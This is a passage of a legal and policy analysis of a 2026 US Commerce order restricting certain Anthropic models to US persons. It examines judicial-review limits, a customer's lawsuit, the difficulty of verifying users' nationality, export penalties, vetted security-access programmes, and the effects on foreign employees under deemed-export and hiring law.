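On the same day, in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, the Court struck down a rule that kept non-citizens out of most federal jobs. The difference was that this rule came from the Civil Service Commission, whose job was to run the civil service. The government defended it on foreign policy and immigration grounds, but the Court held, five to four, that an agency can't justify such a rule with national interests that are not its concern. President Ford soon reimposed the bar by executive order, and lower courts upheld it.

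*Hampton* would therefore be of limited use against Commerce. National security is part of BIS's job, and even if the engineer won, the President could issue the same restriction himself. A US-person restriction also does not exclude permanent residents and refugees, the non-citizens with the best claim to equal treatment.

Her best argument is about the order's purpose. *Hampton* requires a legitimate basis for presuming that a rule was actually meant to serve the interest the government claims. The US official who spoke to Axios said Lutnick's goal was to take the models offline, which has nothing to do with nationality. But an anonymous account in a news story is weak evidence, and in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the case on the first Trump administration's travel ban, the Supreme Court accepted a plausible security reason despite much more public evidence of another motive. A challenge to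 a US-person restriction on this ground would probably fail.

### ECRA's exemption from judicial review

Someone who thinks a federal agency has misread a statute normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The court can require the agency to produce the record behind its decision and can set the decision aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts export control functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The rulemaking exemption allowed BIS to put its November rule into effect before taking comments.

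Commerce must still follow ECRA's own requirements, such as the interagency process in section 4817, but the exemption makes them harder to enforce. A challenger has to argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, and must show a much clearer error than the APA would require. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected such a claim from a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist over forced labour. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared these claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

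The better reading of the rules may well be that using a hosted model is not an export, but a judge could agree and still find that Commerce's contrary reading in the June order was not plainly wrong. The skipped interagency process may be a more promising ground for a challenge, but even then Commerce could rely on § 744.22 instead.

The Supreme Court has long held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court, and section 4821 does not mention them. A challenger can therefore get into court more easily with the free speech argument, which is uncertain, than with the stronger argument about exports.

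### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of suing over the export order, and suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic whose platform relied on Fable 5, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company alleges that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. It asked the court to vacate the order and sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case.

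Legion's APA claim must overcome section 4821. Legion also argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials, Harvard Law Review reports. The Berman Amendment's protection for such materials limits IEEPA, but Lutnick relied on ECRA, so Legion would have to persuade the court that the amendment applies to his order anyway. Legion's ECRA claim raises the export question most directly.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal in the case is publicly known. The government can argue that the case is moot because there is nothing left to decide. Legion's best reply is that a defendant can't usually end a case by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to start again, and Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider in his withdrawal letter. The order also lasted only 18 days, too short for most courts to reach a final judgment. If the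 court dismisses the case as moot, the legal questions will stay open until Commerce imposes similar controls again.

Anthropic's separate dispute over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label gives some idea of how judges respond when the government cites national security against an AI company. The government had to hand over its administrative record, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a parallel case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington, DC, ruled in September that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. The cases involve different statutes from the June order, but the court that decided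 the second case would also hear any appeal in Legion's case.

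## Checking the nationality of users

A US-person restriction works only if the provider can tell which users are US persons. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic said in June that it could not do this at short notice. More time would have solved only part of the problem, because an AI company mostly knows where its customers are, who they are and sometimes who employs them, and none of these facts establishes their legal status.

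### What a provider knows

Someone who opens a paid account gives the provider an email address, card details and often a phone number. The provider also sees the user's IP address each time they send a prompt, and for some services it asks for an identity document.

| What the provider sees | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Work email address | The person has an account with that employer | The employee's citizenship or immigration status |
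| Phone number | The country that issued the number | Where the person is, and their status |
| Payment card | The issuing bank's country, and usually a billing address | Whether the cardholder is the user, and their status |
| Network address | The rough location of the device, or of a service relaying its traffic | Who is using the device |
| Ordinary driving licence | Name, date of birth and face | Citizenship or immigration status |
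| US passport | US citizenship | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Green card | Permanent residence | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Foreign passport | Foreign citizenship | Whether the holder is also a US citizen, permanent resident or refugee |

A filter that relied on location and payment would misclassify both an Indian engineer in Seattle on an H-1B visa and a US citizen living in Beijing. The engineer has an American phone number, bank card, driving licence and employer, just as a US citizen in the same office does. The citizen in Beijing may have a Chinese phone number and network address, and looks like a foreign person until she shows her passport.

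Anthropic already checks some customers' identities. These customers photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, runs the check and accepts documents from most countries, since the aim is to confirm who someone is. To enforce a US-person restriction, Anthropic would have to accept far fewer documents. A US passport or a green card would be enough, but an ordinary driving licence would not, because states also issue those to non-citizens. Only five states offer an "enhanced" licence that does indicate citizenship, according to the *SAVE America Act Fact Sheet* (2026) from NumbersUSA, a group that campaigns for lower immigration. Refugees and people granted asylum would have to rely on their immigration papers.

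A determined person can get around all of these checks. They can hide their location, use someone else's identity, or find an American willing to open an account and hand it over. A live selfie makes a stolen document harder to use, but it doesn't stop the willing American, whose documents are genuine. A user's status can also change. If the engineer in Seattle gets a green card, the provider won't know unless she tells it.

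### Americans without ready proof

About half of Americans have a passport. The Congressional Research Service puts the share at 48% in 2024, and USAFacts' *How many US passports are issued each year?* counts 183.2 million valid passports in fiscal 2025. Most other citizens would have to prove their citizenship with a birth certificate.

The best figures on who can produce proof of citizenship come from the debate over the SAVE America Act, a bill that would require it to register to vote. *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity if the SAVE America Act*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement, draws on a national survey that asked adult citizens whether they had a birth certificate, passport, or naturalisation or citizenship certificate, and whether they could get hold of it the next day. About 9%, or 21.3 million people, could not. PBS reports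 that 3.8 million have no such document at all, so most of the 21.3 million have one but could not get it by the next day. People aged 18 to 24 had the most trouble getting their documents.

Strength In Numbers (2026), a data journalism site, asked registered voters in July how easily they could prove their citizenship. 74% said they could do so very easily and 16% with some effort, while 6% expected a lot of difficulty and 2% said they could not do it. The share who would struggle was 11% among voters earning under $50,000 and 2% among those earning over $150,000. It was 15% among Black voters and 7% among white voters. AI companies' paying customers are probably better off than the average voter, so fewer of them might struggle.

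However, these surveys concern showing documents to an election official, and an online check is harder. A birth certificate has no photo, so the provider would have to match it to a photo ID, and the names often differ after marriage. The Maryland researchers did not ask about changed names, so they treat their figure for women as a minimum. They also estimate that 2.6 million adult citizens lack any government photo ID. None of these surveys covers permanent residents or refugees, whose documents a checking firm would see less often.

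### Government records

The government has better records of nationality than any AI company, but companies can't use them to check their users. The main system is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs for agencies that need to check someone's citizenship or immigration status. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) explains that SAVE used to confirm citizenship only for naturalised citizens and some others who had acquired it through their parents. It now also searches Social Security records, so it can confirm the citizenship of many people who are citizens by birth.

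Each agency that uses SAVE must register and show that it has legal authority to check status. The American Immigration Council notes that private companies can't use SAVE, apart from certain airport operators. Employers can use another federal system, E-Verify, but only for new hires. E-Verify confirms a person's right to work, so an engineer on an H-1B visa would pass.

AI companies would still make some errors if they could use SAVE. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the accuracy of SAVE's manual reviews fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and that DHS cut its target to 97%. Those rates cover only the cases that staff review by hand, so they don't measure SAVE's overall accuracy. The mistakes mainly affect people with unusual histories, such as a child who arrived with a green card and became a citizen through a parent without updating any records. When SAVE flagged 97 voters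 in Travis County, Texas, the county found that the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them. The Texas Tribune found that SAVE had wrongly flagged at least 87 voters across 29 counties.

According to ProPublica, audits have also found that Social Security's citizenship data is often out of date for people who naturalised. A check that relied on it would refuse naturalised Americans more often than those born in the country. One of the codes Social Security returns, "Legal alien, eligible to work", could describe either a green-card holder or an engineer on a work visa, so SAVE would also have to check immigration records to tell them apart.

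### Accounts with other people behind them

When a company buys access for its staff, the provider usually knows the company but has to trust it to know its employees. How well that works depends partly on whether the software lets the company give employees different levels of access. Anthropic lets administrators on its Enterprise plan do this for its advanced security features, but on the smaller Team plan those features go to every user. If a US-person restriction used the same controls, a small firm on the Team plan with one employee who is not a US person would have to upgrade or give up the model.

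Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For its security programme, Anthropic asks these customers to link their cloud account and prove that they administer it. This connects the traffic to a known company but doesn't identify the person who sends each prompt.

Nationality is even harder to check when people use a model through another company's product. Legion LegalTech's platform for lawyers, for example, passed its users' requests to Fable 5, and Anthropic had no direct relationship with those users. Greenberg Traurig points out that some products switch automatically to the newest model, and that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stops it.

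The providers' rules for their security programmes suggest how they might handle this. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a security firm can get approval to use Claude on a client's behalf if its staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. A defensive product can qualify if its customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI forbids resale and use by outside customers in its programme, and refers companies that want to serve such customers to a separate partner scheme. Similar rules for Fable 5 would have removed it from most of the software built on it.

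When an automated agent uses a model, it can be unclear who the user is. Suppose an American company runs an agent that reviews every change proposed to its open-source software. A volunteer in Brazil submits a change, the agent sends the code to a restricted model, and the volunteer reads the review on a public page. The company holds the account, but a foreign person prompted the request and received the review. From 15 December Anthropic will no longer allow API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, in any tier of its security programme. Their replacement gives better evidence of which program sent a request, but the provider still can't see who prompted the program to send it.

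### An illustrative check of a million applicants

Even a fairly accurate check makes many mistakes when enough people go through it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 people apply to use a restricted model and 5% of them are foreign persons. The check stops 98% of the foreign persons and accepts 97% of the US persons.

- Foreign persons admitted: 50,000 × 2% = 1,000
- US persons refused: 950,000 × 3% = 28,500

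The check refuses 77,500 people altogether, and more than a third of them are US persons. The table varies the assumptions.

| Foreign share of applicants | Foreign persons stopped | US persons accepted | Foreign persons admitted | US persons refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 97% | 1,000 | 28,500 |
| 5% | 98% | 91% | 1,000 | 85,500 |
| 5% | 99.8% | 90% | 100 | 95,000 |
| 50% | 98% | 97% | 10,000 | 15,000 |

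The second row uses the Maryland survey and assumes that the 9% of citizens without ready proof all fail and everyone else passes. In the third row, the provider tightens the check, which keeps out 900 more foreign persons and turns away 66,500 more US persons than in the first row. The last row is closer to a product with customers around the world. The numbers would be much larger for a product as widely used as Fable 5. With 100 million applicants, a check with the first row's rates would admit 100,000 foreign persons and refuse 2.85 million US persons.

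A much better check is possible in principle. The government says that E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants. At that rate, a check would wrongly flag fewer than 1,900 of the 950,000 US persons in the example. But E-Verify uses federal records and checks something easier to establish.

The 98% is also an average across everyone the check should stop. Foreign intelligence agents would probably get through much more than 2% of the time, so they would make up a disproportionate share of the thousand people admitted.

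### Penalties for mistakes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation of the EAR. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. For a consumer paying $20 a month, the fixed amount would apply because it is far larger.

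Criminal penalties depend on intent, but civil liability is generally strict, so BIS can fine a company for a violation it didn't intend or know about. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes an exporter that BIS fined $500,000 for 74 shipments to a restricted Chinese company, which a data-entry error had kept out of the exporter's screening system. The firm also reports a $1.7 million penalty for 18 alleged violations by a company that didn't know its sales needed a licence.

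If each of the 1,000 foreign persons in the example counted as one violation, the maximum civil penalty would be about $374 million. BIS could count each answer separately, which would make the maximum far higher. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum. The fines in the two cases averaged about $6,800 and $94,000 per violation, which would come to between $7 million and $94 million for 1,000 violations. This is only a rough guide, because the cases involved physical goods and very different facts. Fines may also rise. BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, said this year that current fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

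The EAR penalise a provider for admitting a foreign person but not for refusing a US person. A cautious company will therefore make its check much stricter than would suit its customers. In the extreme case, it would switch the model off. In the example, this would admit no foreign persons and refuse all 950,000 US persons, and the provider would lose revenue but face no fine. Anthropic had no check on 12 June, so the shutdown was a predictable response, whatever Lutnick intended. If the company had kept serving foreign users and then lost the argument over what counts as an export, it would have been liable for every one of them.

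A company with a good check would probably face a penalty below these maximums, because the U.S. Code allows Commerce to set penalties according to how serious a violation was, how far the company was to blame and whether it cooperated. But this helps only after a violation, and the company would still have to guess which check BIS would consider good enough.

BIS could specify a check, so that companies know what is required, and promise not to penalise those that carry it out properly. It has used a similar approach for chips. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chip sales to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised remote users. A comparable condition for AI models would make a US-person restriction workable for providers, though it would not reduce the number of US persons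 they refuse.

### Vetting by organisation and purpose

Since June, Anthropic and OpenAI have focused on finding out who applicants work for and what they want to do. Anthropic's security programme first covered its Opus and Sonnet models. The company announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would extend the programme to Mythos, and in October it divided access into three tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current model as available to vetted security teams, and to life scientists through a separate programme. OpenAI's equivalent security programme is Daybreak.

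| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity or business check and a description of the work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Evidence of past security work, staff background checks, stricter account security |
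| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches | Review of identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | Review of the organisation, with separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

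The published requirements for these tiers don't include US citizenship or US-person status. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries and promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that future expansions would include organisations overseas. The German volunteer whose code an American hospital depends on could apply for Defense Access as an individual. Anthropic aims to decide such applications in two days, compared with about two months for a BIS licence. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so location can still matter. The government might also consider nationality when helping to review applications for Specialized Access, though Anthropic's description doesn't mention this.

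Evidence of legitimate security work is more relevant than a passport when deciding who can use a hacking tool. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work for a client. A criminal with a stolen American identity might pass a nationality check but would struggle to produce any of this evidence. A foreign intelligence service could set up a convincing firm, but that would take longer than using someone else's passport.

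Vetting has its own gaps. An organisation vouches for its own security controls and background checks, and a spy who works for a genuine firm would get access along with their colleagues. Unlike government licensing officers, the companies also have a commercial interest in approving customers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI also found a technical fault in its identity verification, withdrew access from the affected individual users and asked them to apply again. Neither company publishes how many people it wrongly approves or refuses, so outsiders can't compare their error rates with those of a nationality check.

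The companies can ask for this much evidence only because few customers need to provide it. Anthropic's ordinary models review code and patch known flaws for anyone, and a customer needs the programme only when the safeguards block their work. A company couldn't ask hundreds of millions of people to prove their profession before they use Fable. For a mass-market product, the practical choice is between safeguards that apply to everyone and a quick check of a recorded fact, such as nationality.

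### Privacy and what providers have built

A nationality check would also collect sensitive data about people who have done nothing suspicious. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic's identity checks can involve facial geometry templates, which state privacy laws may treat as biometric data. Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy them but can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. A spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged. A US-person restriction would extend such checks to every user of the restricted model, including Americans.

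HSF Kramer wrote that Anthropic updated its privacy policy after the June order to cover citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply. The policy's text makes this doubtful. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a version that Anthropic published on 8 June, four days before the order. Its passage on verification mentions ID numbers, dates of birth and face geometry, but not citizenship. It does cover any information shown on an identity document, which for a passport includes nationality. The Next Web dates the verification policy to 17 June, so Anthropic may have made a further change after the order. Either way, a policy that permits Anthropic to collect nationality data does not establish that it has a system for using that data to decide who gets access.

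Vetted access also has privacy drawbacks. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' inputs and outputs for 30 days to check for misuse, which is awkward for a security team working on a client's unpublished flaws. The company is preparing a system that would let eligible customers store this data themselves. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, which makes accounts harder to steal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that these users must also pass a government ID check.

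A nationality check could collect less than this. When Anthropic needs to confirm that a user is an adult, it can use a firm called Yoti, which examines the person's face or document, deletes the data and tells Anthropic only whether they passed. Another firm could examine a passport or green card in the same way and report only whether the holder is a US person. But the EAR require exporters to keep records for five years, and a company facing strict liability would want proof of what it had checked. Deleting the documents would be safe for the provider only if BIS agreed that the pass result was sufficient evidence.

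## Foreign nationals employed at AI companies

An AI company knows much more about its employees than about its users, because it has seen their identity documents and holds the visa petitions of those it sponsored. The hard part of applying a US-person restriction to staff is deciding what each foreign employee may still do, since the people who build a model work with it in ways customers don't.

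### Which jobs expose a model

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for screening foreign staff instead of excluding them, and singles out employees with access to weights, source code, unreleased models or evaluations. Unreleased models are sensitive because they are typically more capable than the public version and have fewer safeguards. Before a release, staff test whether the model can help with a chemical weapon or a cyber attack. If it can, the tester may have read information that the government controls, even if no rule covers the model itself.

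The table shows how a company might separate its foreign staff from a restricted model.

| Job | What the employee handles | How to separate the work |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Training code, and the weights at every stage | Keep both on a system that only US persons can enter |
| Server engineer | Weights, and the code that runs them | Automate the work so that nobody opens the files |
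| Tester of hacking or weapons abilities | Answers from an unreleased model | Give these tests to US persons |
| Safety researcher who studies a model's internal workings | Weights and internal calculations | Give the researcher an older model |
| Product engineer or accountant | Answers from the finished model | Unnecessary, unless the rule also covers use |

Separating foreign nationals from other staff would be most disruptive for training engineers, who work on shared code and fix each other's mistakes. It could also make the new model less safe, because a researcher limited to last year's model may miss a fault in the new one.

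The June order also covered use, so it applied to the accountant too. Greenberg Traurig warns that even indirect use by foreign employees, contractors or affiliates can be a deemed export, so a company would have to close accounts and find every internal tool that calls the model. The order's licence requirement was also worldwide, so on its face it covered even an American working in Anthropic's London office.

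The order named only two models, so a foreign engineer could apparently have kept working on their successor until another letter named it too. If the successor reused Fable 5's code or weights, the company would have had to guess whether the order already covered it.

### Licences and technology control plans

Chip makers, aerospace firms, defence contractors and universities have employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule for decades. They usually use a technology control plan, written procedures that set out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. According to Just Security, BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. At a chip maker, this might mean that the files for a controlled design are on a separate server, that a foreign engineer's account can't open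 them, and that her badge doesn't open the laboratory where her colleagues use them.

Logging who opens which file isn't enough at an AI company, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. A Just Security article recommends also logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs would discourage misuse and give the company a record if it later had to report a violation.

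If a foreign employee's job requires controlled technology, the company may need a licence. Exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials check for the risk of diversion. The employee cannot do the controlled work until BIS decides, and BIS can make approval conditional on the safeguards in the control plan.

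BIS's average processing time of 62 days in 2025 covers all types of licence application, so it is only a rough guide to how long a staff licence takes. Under the regulations, agencies must settle an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but some delays don't count towards the limit.

Some idea of the cost comes from the visa figures in Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. The government approved H-1B visas for 219 Anthropic workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. If all of them needed a licence, their applications would add less than 1% to BIS's yearly caseload. But if each of them waited 62 days, the company would lose about 37 person-years of their work on the restricted model:

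219 people × 62 days ÷ 365 = 37 person-years

An AI company that had no work for its H-1B employees because of the access restrictions would still have to pay them, since employers generally can't stop an H-1B worker's wages for lack of work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have started from a presumption of denial for any license application under the section Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in June.

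An employer sponsoring a worker for an H-1B or certain other work visas must certify on Form I-129 that it has reviewed the export rules. It must also state either that it needs no licence to share its technology with the worker, or that it needs one and will withhold the technology until it gets it. An AI company could have truthfully stated in May 2026 that it needed no licence and found on 12 June that its answer was out of date. The requirement doesn't cover some foreign staff, such as recent graduates working on a student visa, because their employers don't file the form.

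The State Department's arms rules are harder to manage than Commerce's rules. They are stricter, and the State Department has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals under them. A company can't always tell in advance which set of rules will cover a model's answer. Just Security concludes that AI companies may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons information, but don't have to keep them away from models in general.

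Control plans work well when the controlled material is a small part of what a company does. Most employees at an aircraft maker, for example, never need the restricted drawings. An AI company's main model is central to its business, so a plan to enforce a US-person restriction on it would have to bar employees who are not US persons from a large share of the work. A plan limited to weights, training code and dangerous tests would be much closer to what chip and defence firms already do.

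### The exemption in the 2025 weights rule

The Biden administration anticipated this problem when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie notes that the rule's control on model weights did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries and territories. If the company had a parent, the parent also had to be headquartered in one of them.

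The exemption depended on the employer, not the employee's nationality. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at Anthropic could have worked on the weights in San Francisco without a licence, but would have needed one to do the same work at the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. Elsewhere, the EAR uses a similar phrase for permanent employees, which covers people employed for at least a year and full-time contractors who work under the company's direction. If BIS had read the exemption the same way, a foreign summer intern would have needed a licence.

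The Biden administration was evidently willing to accept some risk from insiders to keep foreign researchers at work. Lutnick's June letter at first had no such exemption for foreign staff, and the one he granted Anthropic on 26 June covered only Mythos 5. Companies comparing the two measures would have little idea which approach to expect next.

### How many employees a ban would reach

Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that a ban on foreign nationals would lock "most of U.S. labs' own engineers" out of the labs' best models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggests that developing frontier models at all might become illegal because so many foreigners work on them. Most of the figures behind such claims do not count foreign persons.

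| Figure | What it counts | Why it differs from the share of foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) | People born or educated abroad | Includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad |
| More than two thirds of top-tier AI researchers in the United States (MacroPolo) | People trained abroad | Includes the same groups, but misses foreigners who trained in the United States |
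| Up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies (Graylin and Rosenwasser) | People born abroad | Includes naturalised citizens and green-card holders |
| 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 (MacroPolo) | People with a first degree from China | Says nothing about present citizenship, and covers the whole field |
| 219 people at Anthropic, fiscal years 2021 to 2026 (Rahman) | Workers approved for H-1B visas | Leaves out other visas and staff abroad, and may include people who have left or now have green cards |

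Even if 70% of a company's technical staff were born abroad, a ban would reach most of the staff only if fewer than about 29% of those immigrants were US persons. The ban would reach 35% of the staff if half of the immigrants were citizens, permanent residents or refugees, and about 18% if three quarters were. Many researchers who came to the United States as students a decade or more ago will have had time to get a green card, so the claim that a ban would reach "most" engineers is doubtful. It could still be true of particular teams, especially ones that recruit straight from doctoral programmes. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that people who are not US citizens earn the majority of American doctorates in AI-related fields.

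The H-1B count is closer to the number of people a ban would affect, but it is incomplete. It omits people on O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability and are often held by senior researchers. Just Security notes that company-level figures on foreign talent are not public. There is therefore no good figure for the share of AI company staff that a US-person restriction would exclude. The companies could easily produce one, and it would inform the debate over restrictions.

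The share also depends on immigration policy. The United States limits how many green cards go to people from any one country each year, so Indian and Chinese engineers can wait many years for one. A British engineer hired on the same day may become a US person much sooner, so a restriction would fall more heavily on Indian engineers than on British ones for reasons unrelated to security. Any measure that slows green cards increases the number of people a US-person restriction excludes. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the programme for labour certification, which many workers need to get a green card.

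### Hiring law

Section 1324b, which defines "protected individuals", forbids employers with more than three staff to discriminate against them by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It exempts discrimination "required in order to comply with law, regulation, or executive order", or required by a government contract.

This law is compatible with the export rules because the EAR take their definition of protected individuals from section 1324b, so everyone the hiring law protects is a US person. A company that applies a US-person restriction exactly as written never has to turn away a protected worker for lack of citizenship, and so never needs the exception. It can violate the hiring law by excluding more people than the restriction requires.

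General Motors combined its export check with its check of every new employee's right to work, and required green-card holders to show a foreign passport, which they did not need for either check. It paid a $365,000 civil penalty in 2023. The Justice Department advises employers to keep the two checks separate. The standard right-to-work form also does not reliably show who is a US person. Someone granted asylum, who is a US person, ticks the same box as an engineer on an H-1B visa, who is not, so a company has to ask a separate question to tell them apart.

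The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023 over a broader exclusion. It alleged that from 2018 to 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and refused to consider them, while wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. According to the department, only one of SpaceX's more than 10,000 hires in that period had identified himself as an asylee in his application, and SpaceX hired him after the investigation began. The jobs included cooks and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

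No court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. A federal judge in Texas halted the case in November 2023 because he thought the Justice Department's administrative judges were probably appointed unconstitutionally, and the department dropped the case in February 2025. The outcome gives AI companies little reassurance, because the department's published guidance still rejects the reading of export law that it accused SpaceX of using.

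An employer that wrongly refuses to hire a refugee can be fined or ordered to hire them, unlike a provider that wrongly refuses a customer. This gives companies some reason not to exclude too many people, but it may not be strong enough, since General Motors' entire penalty was smaller than the maximum civil fine for a single export violation.

Section 1324b covers hiring and firing but not work assignments, so it would rarely help a refugee whose employer moved her off a restricted model. It also doesn't protect H-1B engineers from citizenship discrimination, so they would have to rely on other laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, but in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) the Supreme Court held that this does not in itself prevent an employer from requiring citizenship. Some appeals courts have read an older civil rights law, 42 U.S.C.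 § 1981, as barring private employers from discriminating against non-citizens.

These laws matter most if a company excludes foreign staff without an order, perhaps to reassure Washington, because it can't argue that federal law left it no choice, as an employer following a Commerce order can. Excluding only Chinese engineers would also expose the company to a claim of national-origin discrimination. A US-person rule would be easier to defend under Title VII because it treats every foreign nationality alike, but it excludes far more people who pose no particular risk.

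### Proposals to exclude foreign staff

Officials were already thinking about foreign employees before the June order. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, filed a court declaration in the dispute over Anthropic's supply chain risk label. According to 董's article *Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Michael noted that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals to build its models. He argued that this increased the risk from adversaries if those employees were subject to their home country's intelligence law.

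Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials then suggested a general restriction barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, but that industry pushback kept it out of the June executive order on AI testing. Ten days after Trump signed that order, Lutnick's letter imposed much the same restriction on one company. The administration had meanwhile issued a security memorandum offering AI companies help with vetting their staff, which would make little sense if it had decided to exclude foreign employees.

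The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that the letter alarmed other companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued strongly to the government that building AI needs the best people from around the world. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) adds that Kwon found the situation hard to interpret and that OpenAI was still working out what it meant for the rest of the industry. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, warned employees not to coordinate a response with contacts at Anthropic or other AI companies, because of antitrust rules. This may be one reason the companies, which all recruit from the same pool, made no joint public protest.

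Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the government is especially worried about Chinese citizens working on frontier models and wants AI companies to have strong controls. If that is the real concern, a bar on all foreign staff is much too broad, for the same reason that a bar on all foreign users is.

Keeping foreigners out also has support outside government. In October, Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI safeguards, published an "America First AI Policy" platform, which Semafor covered in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Visa restrictions would act earlier than a rule on access because they determine who can come to work in the United States. On their own, they would still let an AI company hire an engineer excluded this way to work in London. Adding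 a worldwide export control like the one in June would prevent that engineer from accessing the controlled models there.

Anthropic told investors in October that its political positions could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the government plans such action. But Anthropic's history with the administration makes it more than a formality.

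### Security gains and lost talent

Excluding foreign staff could protect a company's weights, know-how, and unreleased models. The case is strongest for weights, because a thief who copies them gets the whole model. But very few employees need to copy weights, and a company can remove that ability from everyone else, including Americans. It can also require two people to approve any transfer. With these controls in place, barring the foreign staff who still have access to the weights would add some protection, but much less than at a company with loose controls.

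Restricting access does not remove the know-how that foreign employees already have. If an engineer who has spent five years training frontier models loses interesting work because her employer closes her account, she can leave and take that knowledge to a competitor in her home country, which is the outcome the deemed-export rule exists to prevent. The best-known precedent is extreme, but it shows how much harm one departure can do. Qian Xuesen was a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government withdrew his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties, held him in the country for five years, and then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles.

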